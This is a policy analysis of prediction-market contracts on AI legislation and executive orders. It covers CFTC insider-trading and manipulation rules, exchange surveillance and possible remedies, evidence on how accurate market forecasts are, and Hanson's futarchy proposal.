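The main statute is the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces. The agency's Rule 180.1 makes it illegal to intentionally or recklessly defraud other traders. The rule also covers insider trading, but only when someone breaches a duty of trust and confidence, such as an employee's duty to an employer. Macey and Enriques note that when the CFTC adopted the rule, it expressly declined to require that traders have equal information. Someone who learns a secret lawfully and owes nobody a duty to keep it may trade on it.

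The Act also prohibits deliberate price manipulation, but this is hard to prove. A trader who spends $500 to push up the price of a contract on an AI bill makes no false statement, and her order looks like one from someone who thinks the contract is underpriced. The CFTC would need evidence of her intent, such as a message about the headlines she hoped to produce.

Rule 180.1 fits outcome manipulation best when the trader also misleads people, as the CFTC said George Santos did. A senator who buys No contracts and then openly votes against the bill is harder to accuse of fraud. The CFTC's enforcement staff took a broad view in a February 2026 advisory, described in the law firm K&L Gates's *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026). They wrote that a candidate who traded on his own candidacy had potentially defrauded the people on the other side of his trades, though this is the staff's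 interpretation of the law and not a court ruling.

The Act also bars federal employees from using nonpublic information from their jobs to trade futures, options or swaps for personal gain. They may not leak such information for personal gain either, and nobody who receives such a leak may knowingly trade on it. Congress passed this "Eddie Murphy rule" in 2010 and extended it to members of Congress and their staff in 2012. The nickname refers to the star of *Trading Places*, a 1983 film about traders who get hold of a secret crop report.

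These prohibitions clearly apply to event contracts only if the contracts are swaps or another product that the Act covers, and Van Dyke's lawyers dispute that they are. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of a swap, which includes a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence." Passing a law that would cost AI developers millions of dollars fits that description more easily than scoring a touchdown does.

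Exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation." They can certify that a contract complies instead of seeking permission to list it, and trading can begin shortly afterward.

### Four people who might trade

Suppose an AI clause is about to go into a defense bill, and the White House is about to issue an executive order on AI. Four people are tempted to bet: a Senate aide who negotiated the clause, a White House lawyer drafting the order, an AI company's lobbyist who has heard about both, and an outside analyst who has predicted both from hearings and speeches.

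| Person | Fraud and breach of confidence | Government information | Could this person's influence make a contract easy to manipulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate aide | Illegal to trade on what the aide learned in confidence | Illegal to trade on nonpublic information from the job | Yes, if one clause can settle it |
| White House drafter | The same | The same | Yes, if a short delay can settle it |
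| AI company lobbyist | Illegal only if it deceives traders or breaches a duty | Illegal if an official leaked it for personal gain | Rarely, without allies |
| Outside analyst | Legal if the research is honest | Doesn't apply to the analyst's own research | No |

Senate aides face an extra ban because the Senate changed its standing rules in April 2026 to prohibit senators and their staff from trading on prediction markets, K&L Gates reports. This ban is easier to enforce than one on using secret information, because nobody has to prove what an aide knew. But it doesn't cover House aides or White House staff.

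Whether the lobbyist can legally bet depends largely on where the information came from. If the company is secretly about to drop its opposition to the clause, the lobbyist can't use that plan for private bets, although the company itself probably can. If a White House official described the order at an ordinary consultation, the official probably had policy reasons, so the ban on leaks for personal gain may not apply. Even if the lobbyist knew almost as much as the drafter, the bet could well be legal unless the lobbyist had promised confidentiality or owed the employer a duty not to use the information.

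The listing rule requires the exchange to consider whether people like the aide and the drafter could decide a contract's outcome on their own, but it doesn't punish any of the four. A contract on whether a named bill becomes law gives such people less scope to do this than one that depends on a single clause.

### What the CFTC did in 2026

Over the year the CFTC became friendlier to prediction markets in general but more suspicious of contracts whose outcome one person controls. In February, under its new chairman Michael Selig, it withdrew a 2024 proposal to restrict political and sports contracts. In March its staff warned exchanges that some contracts are at higher risk of manipulation. According to the trade site InGame, the staff's sports examples included contracts that settle on the action of one person or a small group, such as the officials at a game.

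In September, CFTC staff told exchanges that they must now make a stronger case before they list a contract on whether someone will say a word or attend an event, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* (2026). In November, Kalshi paused its contracts on President Trump's remarks to comply with a CFTC order, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* (2026).

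*CFTC flags manipulation risk in prediction market contracts tied to individual conduct* (Randall, 2026) describes the September advisory as covering a named person's "words or actions." Signing an executive order is also such an action, so a contract on one might need the same stronger case. But an order usually passes through several offices before it is signed, which makes it harder to fake or improvise than a word in a speech.

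On December 4 the CFTC approved a final rule on its power from Congress to ban contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if they are contrary to the public interest. Under the rule, a contract "involves" one of these only if it settles on something that happens in that activity, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

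Contracts on AI laws should generally fall outside this review. When the CFTC proposed the rule in June, it listed legislative votes and enactments of laws among the excluded subjects, but didn't mention executive orders. It added that contracts on the excluded subjects still must not be readily susceptible to manipulation. An AI contract could fall within the review if, for example, it paid when an army used an autonomous weapon in an attack.

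The agency has also pursued individual traders. In March, its enforcement director called it a "myth" that insider trading laws don't apply to prediction markets, and cases followed over the Maduro raid, Google's search rankings and Santos's bets. None of these cases concerned an AI policy decision.

### Congress and the states

The Senate passed its first bill on prediction markets, the DEATH BETS Act, by voice vote on November 19, 2026. The bill would bar CFTC-regulated exchanges from offering contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death, according to *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* (Grigera Naón, 2026). It would also ban contracts whose outcomes mainly depend on someone's death, even if their wording doesn't mention death. It doesn't target contracts on AI policy. The bill will lapse unless the House passes it before the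 current Congress ends in early January.

Other bills would affect AI contracts much more. K&L Gates counted at least 21 on prediction markets by August, none of which had left committee:

- Some would prohibit officials from trading if they have relevant nonpublic information or could reasonably obtain it through their work.
- Others would ban certain officials from trading event contracts altogether. The versions that cover the president, members of Congress and the top five executive pay levels could miss the junior staff who draft an order.
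- The STOP Corrupt Bets Act would prohibit contracts on actions by the US government. The Event Contract Enforcement Act would do the same for state and local governments as well.

Either of the two named acts would probably remove contracts on AI laws and executive orders from Kalshi. Closing this market on regulated exchanges would end most of its problems there. Democrats, who have been the industry's loudest critics, won both chambers in the midterms, so similar bills may do better in the next Congress.

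Several states argue that the exchanges are unlicensed gambling businesses. The CFTC replies that event contracts are swaps and that federal law overrides state gambling laws on the exchanges the agency regulates. In April 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Kalshi against New Jersey, though only in a preliminary ruling on sports contracts. Federal judges in Michigan and New York later refused to block state enforcement, while one in Minnesota blocked a state law banning prediction markets. In July a Michigan court told Kalshi to cancel certain trades by state residents, and the CFTC ordered Kalshi to honor them.

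Most of these cases concern sport, and the reasoning against the exchanges doesn't carry over easily to AI policy. The Michigan federal judge held that sports contracts lack the inherent link to economic consequences that a swap requires, but a contract on AI regulation has a much better claim to such a link. The bigger danger to AI contracts may be the loss of sports revenue, because sport provides most of Kalshi's trading and helps pay for its other contracts.

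### What Kalshi and Polymarket check

Kalshi's terms bar people from trading any contract whose outcome they can influence, directly or indirectly. That should exclude the Senate aide and the White House drafter, and the lobbyist too if "indirectly" includes lobbying. Macey and Enriques report that both Kalshi and Polymarket revised their rulebooks in early 2026 to stop candidates from betting on their own races and employees from trading contracts tied to their employers. The employer rule would stop the lobbyist from betting on the company's product launch, but it may not cover bets on a law that affects the whole industry.

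To enforce such rules, an exchange must know who its customers are. Kalshi can compare its users with lists of campaign staff, as it did during the midterms. From January 29, 2027, a new CFTC rule will change how exchanges report trading in event contracts and require them to collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026).

The rule doesn't help with Polymarket's unsupervised international exchange, where traders have been able to bet without showing identification. Polymarket's AI safety contract appears to trade there. Prosecutors can sometimes connect an anonymous account to a person, as they say they did with Van Dyke, but they are less likely to try over a $57 bet on an AI bill.

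### Banning the trader or the contract

Macey and Enriques would allow lawful informed trading and keep certain contracts off the exchanges. They argue that stock markets finance companies and people's retirements, while prediction markets create only the information in their prices, which informed traders usually improve. They would still punish people who breach a confidence or misuse classified information. But a general ban on trading with nonpublic information would also threaten an analyst who trades on their own unpublished vote count. They cite Gomez-Cram's team, which found that skilled outsiders produce much of these markets' accuracy.

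That finding also supports keeping insiders out. If outsiders supply most of the accuracy, banning officials from trading would remove little information and might add some by reassuring market makers.

Macey and Enriques base their proposal on contracts on insurance law. The law doesn't recognize a life insurance policy taken out by a stranger, because the stranger would have a reason to want the insured person dead. They want exchanges and the CFTC to refuse "corruption-prone" contracts in the same way, rather than wait to prosecute manipulation. These are contracts that depend on events a trader can materially influence. They think society would lose little without them. All the contracts outstanding on Kalshi and Polymarket's US exchange are worth less than $500 million, compared with about $60 trillion for US stocks.

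Read literally, Macey and Enriques's definition would remove most contracts on AI policy, since any senator can materially influence an AI bill. But they are mainly concerned with granular events that identifiable people control and that have little social value, such as which words someone will say. An executive order on AI is hard to classify on this basis because one person controls it, but companies and state governments could use a good forecast of it.

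Mitts and Ofir, along with the sponsors of several bills, favor stronger rules against insiders. For AI policy, the best argument for such rules is that trading could affect how officials do their jobs. An official who is buying contracts gains from keeping a decision secret until she has finished buying, so she may be tempted to delay the announcement. Current law also leaves gaps, such as the lobbyist's case.

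The objection about the analyst is a good argument against a general ban on using nonpublic information, but a weak one against a ban on trading by officials, which depends on a person's job rather than on what they know. A broad ban on officials would make prices less accurate if many honest officials were improving them with their general expertise, but there is little evidence that they are.

The exchanges' alternative is to rely on their own surveillance. They see every order as it arrives and can freeze an account long before a court could act. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC enforcement brings another event contracts case* (2026) describes a case in which the exchange itself found the trading, investigated it and referred it to the CFTC. Kalshi said in February that it had opened more than 200 investigations.

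Until that month, however, no regulated exchange had disciplined anyone for alleged manipulation of an event contract, according to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*. Kalshi then announced two cases. Its software flagged one trader, a video editor, for winning almost every bet on unlikely outcomes. Kalshi identified the other, a candidate for governor, from social media videos that appeared to show him trading. A White House drafter who placed one bet through a friend's account would leave neither kind of evidence. There is also no public list of people who have seen a draft executive order, as there is of a campaign's paid staff.

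Surveillance is therefore useful but not enough for AI policy contracts. Banning officials from trading would make it more effective, because the exchange would only have to identify the trader.

### What the remedies would cost in information

Exchanges and regulators could also change how the contracts work. Subsidized liquidity addresses thin trading. If a sponsor of Hanson's automated market maker raises b from $1,000 to $10,000, pushing the price becomes ten times as expensive. But the rewards for knowing more than the market also grow tenfold. The table shows average gains and losses for someone who starts buying Yes at 13%:

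| Trader | b = $1,000 | b = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulator who pushes the price to 30% when the true chance is 13% | Loses $80 | Loses $804 |
| Analyst who correctly puts the chance at 20% and buys up to that price | Gains $19 | Gains $191 |
| Insider who knows the bill will pass and buys up to 99% | Gains $2,030 | Gains $20,302 |

With the larger subsidy, the analyst almost covers the $200 cost of her vote count. The subsidy does not itself make the price less informative, but it makes the contract much more attractive to insiders and to anyone who can get the bill passed.

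Exchanges that use order books can instead pay market makers to post offers. In August, CFTC staff told exchanges to describe the terms of such programs fully, according to Willkie's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026). The terms matter because a program that pays for volume instead of standing offers could encourage wash trading.

Position limits, which cap how many contracts one trader may hold, would reduce the insider's profit. In the market with b = $10,000, the analyst buys about 5,150 contracts. A cap at that level would leave her profit unchanged but cut the insider's from about $20,300 to $4,300. It would likewise reduce the profit from manipulating the outcome.

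The same cap would not have blocked the $500 order in the thin market, which bought only 3,350 contracts. A cap of 1,000 would have kept that order from moving the last traded price. But even if the analyst could buy all 1,000 contracts at 13 cents, she would expect to make only $70, so she would have no reason to do the research. Any cap also depends on identity checks, because a trader with five anonymous accounts can hold five times the limit.

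Clearer settlement rules address ambiguous wording and settlement manipulation. The CFTC's June proposal, for example, would treat a contract on whether Maduro was out of office as involving assassination unless its terms listed which ways of leaving counted, such as resignation or electoral defeat. An exchange could similarly list which AI provisions count, or offer a separate contract on each of the four provisions in Polymarket's AI safety contract. Readers would learn more from each price, but four contracts would divide an already small amount of trading.

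Requiring a measure to stay in force for six months, which would rule out brief moratoriums, has another drawback. If cash earns 5% a year, a trader who pays 87 cents for a No contract gives up about 2 cents in interest by waiting six more months for the payout. Low Yes prices would therefore become less precise.

Disclosing who holds large positions would help people recognize when a price depends on one or two traders, as Intrade's did in 2012. If readers knew that an AI company held most of the No contracts on a bill, they could discount the price. But skilled traders would lose some of their advantage because others could copy them, so some would do less research. Exchanges could limit this copying by publishing the share held by the largest few accounts without naming the owners. For futures, the CFTC already publishes weekly figures that group large positions by type of trader.

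The bluntest remedy is to ban contracts on decisions made by one person. This would prevent outcome manipulation and insider trading on those decisions at exchanges that complied, but those exchanges would no longer produce prices for executive orders and governors' vetoes, which are among the most important decisions in AI policy. A narrower ban could cover only contracts on the exact date or wording of an order, because drafters have the most control over those details and the public learns least from prices on them.

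Some forecasting would continue even under a full exclusion, since Metaculus users predict executive orders without betting money. But some traders would probably move to Polymarket's international exchange, where an official can bet without giving a name.

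## How far market prices can inform AI policy

The public would lose little from a ban on executive-order contracts if their prices were poor forecasts. Prediction markets have forecast some subjects well, but these are mostly interest rates, inflation and elections, which differ from AI policy in important ways.

### How to score a forecast

Two common measures of accuracy are calibration and the Brier score. Calibration is how closely prices match how often events happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

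Suppose Congress considers ten AI bills and passes one:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10% for every bill | 0.090 |
| 0% for every bill | 0.100 |
| 50% for the bill that passed, 5% for the rest | 0.027 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one bill from another. The second scores almost as well, even though it ruled out the only bill that passed.

Low scores are easy to get when most answers are No. *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) reports a study by Kalshi's own researchers in which the exchange's prices scored 0.02 just before closing and about 0.09 three months earlier. The forecaster who said 10% for every bill also scored 0.09. That score is more impressive on Kalshi, because *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) finds that about 38% of contracts there settle Yes, and answering 38% every time would score about 0.24. On a set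 of contracts about new bills, though, a score of 0.09 might reflect only the knowledge that most bills fail.

Polymarket has advertised that its prices were on the right side of 50% in 90.4% of markets a month before they settled. But Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) point out in *Whether Is Not When* that 74% of Polymarket's Yes/No markets have settled No, so a person who always said No would be right that often.

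### Rates, earnings and elections

The best results come from economic contracts. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, compared Kalshi's forecasts since 2022 with the usual benchmarks, which are a Bloomberg survey of economists for inflation and unemployment, and futures contracts for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The table shows the average error on the day of the announcement, in percentage points, using the median of Kalshi's implied distribution:

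| Announcement | Benchmark | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| Federal Reserve's rate | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi has a perfect record on interest rates, but its advantage over the futures market came from one meeting, in September 2024, when its traders favored the half-point cut that the Federal Reserve then made. Its improvement on headline inflation is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Still, matching professional forecasters while updating all day is an achievement.

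*Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that Polymarket's prices the day before an earnings announcement correctly predicted whether the company would beat the original estimate in 77% of cases, compared with 62% for analysts' latest forecasts. However, 74% of the companies beat that estimate, so answering Yes every time would have been nearly as accurate as the market.

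Two studies of prediction markets in the 2024 election reach opposite conclusions. One of them, *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025), examined more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of markets on the small exchange PredictIt favored the correct outcome, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. However, the exchanges listed different questions, and this measure penalizes prices that correctly reflect uncertainty. If an exchange prices ten events at 60% and six of them happen, its prices are perfectly calibrated, but it is right only six times out of ten. The study's other finding is harder to dismiss, because prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges, and at most one of two different prices can be correct.

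*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses trading data that Kalshi supplied. In the national race, four markets without tight betting limits had average Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 over the final month, while three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. But this was a single event. A market that gave Donald Trump a 58% chance every day would have scored 0.42² = 0.176, and a model that said 50% would have scored 0.25. If Kamala Harris had won, the same market would have scored 0.58² = 0.336 and the model still 0.25. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but those states tend to swing together, so they aren't seven independent tests.

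The contracts most like those on AI bills, Kalshi's 24 markets on individual House districts, did worse. Kalshi opened them six days before the election, and they drew less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. They scored 0.241, while FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192.

### Surprises and policy decisions

Fan and colleagues identified 208 military and diplomatic events with no announced date, such as the February 2026 strike on Iran, and found when the first news report of each one appeared. One day before that report, prices favored the correct outcome for only 56% of the events. For 51 scheduled interest-rate decisions, prices were right every time. An executive order that the White House hasn't announced is more like the military and diplomatic events.

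Contract deadlines explain some of the misses. A week before the Iran strike, a contract on a strike by February 28 cost 20 cents, while one on a strike by December 31 cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely but not imminent. Similarly, a low price on an AI bill "before 2027" is compatible with a high chance of regulation by 2030. Fan and colleagues recommend reading all the deadlines together, which isn't possible when an exchange lists only one.

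Political prices also tend to sit too close to 50%. Le fitted a curve to 58.7 million Kalshi trades:

log(true odds) = a + b × log(odds implied by the price)

When a = 0, a value of b above 1 means that favorites are underpriced and long shots are overpriced. For political contracts, b is 1.83 a week before closing, so a price of 70 cents implies about an 83% chance. More than a month before closing, b is 1.73, so a price of 13 cents would imply about a 3.6% chance. This correction is much larger than Bürgi and colleagues' estimates suggest for long shots. The calculation leaves out the intercept a, and Le's political category includes elections, so for an AI bill the 3.6% figure is only a reason to suspect that the price is too high.

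There is little evidence on how well prediction markets forecast policy. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything*, whose author built Google's internal prediction market, counted 1,710 markets on policy outcomes with $1.42 billion in volume. Nearly half of that volume concerned a government shutdown, Judy Shelton's possible nomination to lead the Federal Reserve, and a ban on TikTok. The author judged busy policy markets to be accurate, but the published scores combine policy with wars, recessions and other subjects.

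In that combined sample, higher volume was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. Contracts on AI bills usually last that long, so their low volume suggests that their prices are less accurate. Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19 averaged about $8,000 in volume, and several were far off. One on German case numbers traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, then settled Yes.

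### What a few results can prove

Only a few AI policy contracts have settled, and most of those settled No. Suppose five contracts each traded at 10 cents and all settled No. Those results are compatible with a true chance of Yes of 2%, 10% or 30%. All five would settle No 90% of the time if the true chance was 2%, 59% of the time if it was 10%, and 17% of the time if it was 30%.

Distinguishing a true rate of 10% from one of 15% would take roughly 140 contracts priced at 10%, enough to make the 5-point gap twice the typical sampling error. The contracts would also have to be independent. Five AI bills in the same Congress aren't, because a party leader who changed their mind could block them all.

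People draw conclusions about prediction markets from single results. In August 2026, a candidate named Hong lost a Wisconsin primary that traders had given Hong about a 95% chance of winning. A founder of Kalshi replied that "5% is not 0%," according to Fortune (2026). That is a fair defense, but by the same reasoning a single success is weak evidence that a market is accurate. Before the Federal Reserve held rates steady in July, Kalshi's price was up to 10 points higher than the futures market's. Hoffman called this an enormous advantage for anyone who had trusted Kalshi, but one meeting can't show which price was better.

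Even a long record of good scores wouldn't rule out interference. In the earlier example of 200 identical bills, feedback left half at 10% and half at 70%, with a Brier score of 0.15. If every bill had a 40% chance regardless of its price, the best possible forecaster would score 0.24. Feedback would make the market look more accurate. Outcome manipulation can have the same effect. An official who buys Yes up to 95 cents and then signs the order gives the market a nearly perfect score of 0.0025.

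### Forecasts with no money at stake

Metaculus users, expert panels and RAND's forecasters answer similar questions without buying contracts. That protects their forecasts from some distortions but not others:

| Problem | Does it affect forecasts without a stake? |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | Yes |
| Few participants | Yes, and old forecasts can go stale |
| Cost of waiting for a payout | No |
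| Feedback from publication | Yes, if decision-makers read the forecast |
| Manipulation of the number | Possible through false answers or extra accounts, but not by spending more on contracts |
| Changing the outcome to win | Much less likely, since only reputation is at stake |
| Insiders | They can't profit, so they also have less reason to reveal what they know |

The annual State of AI Report ran into the wording problem when it predicted that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* explains that the December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court but didn't ban them. The forecasters considered the first half of the prediction resolved but conceded that the distinction would matter for grading. On Kalshi, the same wording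 would have led to a dispute over traders' payouts.

It isn't clear whether real-money markets are more accurate than other forecasting methods. Hoffman reports that Kalshi's forecasts three months ahead scored about as well as those of "superforecasters," people with unusually good forecasting records, but the two groups answered different questions. Asterisk found too little overlap between real-money markets and Metaculus or Manifold to compare them. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports an average calibration error below one percentage point on Hypermind, which had about a million trades in 12 years, compared with more than a billion on Polymarket. The comparison is Hypermind's own, but it suggests that good forecasts don't require billions of dollars.

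For an AI bill, a forecast from people with no stake in the outcome is most useful as a check on the price in a thinly traded market. If the forecast and the price are both 10%, manipulation is a less likely explanation for the price, provided the forecasters didn't just copy it. If they differ by 20 percentage points, the first step is to check whether the forecast question and the market question are worded the same way.

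### Would the rule help?

All of these forecasts concern whether a rule will pass. A legislator deciding how to vote needs to know whether the rule would help, and can't learn that from even a perfect forecast of its passage.

Robin Hanson, who designed the automated market maker described earlier, proposed using conditional contracts to inform policy. A conditional contract takes effect only if a specified decision is made. Otherwise, traders get their money back. Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy." Voters or their representatives would choose a measure of success, and traders would estimate which policy would do best on that measure.

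Suppose Congress is considering a pause on training the most powerful AI models. Two contracts each pay $1 if a major AI accident happens within five years. One counts only if the pause becomes law this year, and the other only if it doesn't. If the first costs less, the pause appears to make an accident less likely.

That conclusion can be badly wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alarming evidence about AI systems will emerge this year, and that the pause would halve the risk of an accident in either case:

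| | Chance | Accident risk without the pause | Accident risk with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming evidence | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| No alarming evidence | 80% | 5% | 2.5% |

Averaged over both cases, the pause would cut the risk from 14% to 7%. But suppose Congress passes it only after alarming evidence, and even then only half the time. The contract that counts if the pause passes is then worth 25 cents. The other covers a 10% chance of alarming evidence without a pause and an 80% chance of no such evidence, so it is worth

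(0.10 × 50¢ + 0.80 × 5¢) / 0.90 = 10¢

In market prices, a pause that halves the risk of an accident can appear to raise it from 10% to 25%. This can happen even when traders are right, because accidents are more common in the situations where Congress acts. The prices reflect this correlation and don't measure the law's effect on risk.

The blogger Dynomight makes this objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, as the blogger Anders_H did ten years earlier in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that the bias arises when new information comes out after traders set prices but before someone decides. The remedy is to trade just before the decision. In the example, contracts that opened after the alarming evidence became public would cost 25 cents with the pause and 50 cents without it, which is the right comparison.

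This works only if traders know everything relevant that Congress knows. If members have had a classified briefing, traders can still infer bad news from a vote for a pause. Hanson would allow trading by people with access to the decision-makers' information. For AI policy, those people include Senate aides and White House lawyers, whom insider trading rules are meant to exclude. The government could publish the briefing instead, unless it has to stay secret.

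Hanson argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that serious distortions of this kind are rare. A pause on AI development could easily be an exception, because an alarming incident is one of the most likely reasons for Congress to pass it.

### Letting the market or a lottery decide

Dynomight argues that promising to follow the market doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a regulator will adopt whichever of two rules has the higher-priced contract. Each contract pays $1 if its rule is adopted and works, and is refunded if its rule isn't adopted. Rule A has a 60% chance of working. Rule B has a 59% chance, but before the regulator decides, a study may reveal for certain whether it works. A trader should pay more for B. If the study is favorable, she wins $1. If it isn't, B's price collapses, the regulator picks A and she gets her money back.

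Bolton Bailey ran a version of this test with real traders and two coins. The traders bid the riskier coin well above the better one. Prices were right by the close, but by then Bailey had revealed which kind of coin the riskier one was. Hanson accepts that such prices are biased and says decision-makers should avoid the sequence that causes the bias.

A more reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. Congress could commit in advance to a 5% chance that a coin toss, rather than its own decision, would determine whether the pause took effect. The contracts would count only if the coin toss was used. Because the coin toss would be unrelated to AI risk, the contracts would be worth 7 cents with the pause and 14 cents without it, and the difference would be the pause's true effect.

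Because the lottery has to be real, Congress would have to accept a 2.5% chance of a pause it might have rejected, and the same chance of having no pause when it wanted one. A regulator must also give reasons for its decisions, and could not cite a random draw as a reason. Traders would have little incentive to get the prices right, because each contract would count only one time in 40. Someone who bought a contract worth 14 cents for 9 cents would expect to gain an eighth of a cent. If the lottery were a year away, the same 9 cents would earn more than three times as much in a savings account paying 5%.

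Randomizing is more practical for small decisions. A regulator with the budget to inspect only half the companies using AI in hiring might choose them by lottery, and traders could forecast complaints in each group. But the regulator would eventually have the trial's results, so the market would only provide an earlier estimate. Randomizing would work less well for rules on the few companies that build the most powerful models, because chance differences between two tiny groups could hide a rule's effect.

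Conditional forecasts have also attracted little interest. Metaculus has tried them, but a former chief technology officer there reports in Asterisk that the people who might use the answers haven't adopted them.

### Who uses the prices

Journalists are the clearest users of prediction markets, as the 1,582 quoted odds in Ibrahim and Zaki's study show. Government interest is mostly limited to research and proposals. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) treated the study by Diercks and colleagues as a major endorsement, and the study does recommend Kalshi's data for informing monetary policy. But it is a staff working paper that explicitly doesn't represent the Federal Reserve's views, and it doesn't report that officials have used Kalshi's prices to set rates. An article in a US Army intelligence bulletin, cited by Fan and colleagues, likewise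 proposed using Polymarket odds as early warnings.

The documented uses of prediction market prices in AI policy are news articles such as Miller's. No official appears to have publicly cited such a price as a reason for a decision about AI. Asterisk found dozens of markets on AI, with $25 million in volume on which company would have the top model by a certain date, but doubted that a policymaker choosing a regulation would learn much from them. If officials don't use these prices, a bad price does less harm and a good one brings less benefit. A bad price can still do some harm because, as Nechepurenko notes, a poorly calibrated market can be influential.

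### Appraising one contract

Polymarket's contract on an AI safety bill before 2027 cost 9 cents on June 3, 2026. An analyst briefing a legislator that day could have checked it as follows:

| Check | Finding | What to make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Any one of four provisions, in any bill the president signs by December 31 | A narrow clause might count |
| Spread and depth | A 1-cent spread in mid-May, but only $1,900 in standing offers | Moves of a few points mean little |
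| Recent volume | About $1,250 since mid-May, while the price fell 21 points | Neither 30% nor 9% has much money behind it |
| Holders | Almost 600 past traders, with public accounts but no names | Check how much the largest accounts hold |
| Control | Congress and the president, or a few negotiators if one clause is enough | Sudden moves could come from insiders |
| Prices elsewhere | Kalshi 17%, Metaculus 21%, Manifold 24% | All three ask different questions |

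The depth figure is uncertain. Struct listed $13,492 of liquidity slightly earlier, so either traders had withdrawn most of their offers by mid-May or the two sites measure liquidity differently.

The questions that drew higher numbers elsewhere each count something that Polymarket's doesn't, so they don't show that its 9% was too low. Manifold's, for example, would settle Yes on a law that only overrode state AI rules. The 9% may even have been too high. Betting No ties up money until the market settles, so the price could have stayed at 9 cents even if every trader put the probability at 6%. Le's curve would convert a 9-cent price to a probability below 2%.

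With evidence this weak, the analyst should build her own estimate and use the price as a check. Using the earlier distinction between broad and narrow laws, her assumptions might be:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a broad law | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of only a narrow law | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Chance that a narrow law counts | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Chance that the contract pays | 3% | 6.5% | 12% |

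These inputs are judgments. The first is based on the lack of any major AI bill close to a vote, and the last on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which didn't count in 2025. A defensible range for the contract was therefore 3% to 12%, which includes the market price. But the legislator probably wants to know about a broad law, for which the range is 1% to 4%.

By December 5, with 26 days left, the same assumptions would give only about 0.4% to 1.6% if a qualifying law were equally likely on any day. But one is more likely in December, because Congress often finishes its annual defense bill then, and that bill is a natural place for a narrow AI clause. At that point, an analyst would learn more from searching the bill's text for the four provisions than from the price.
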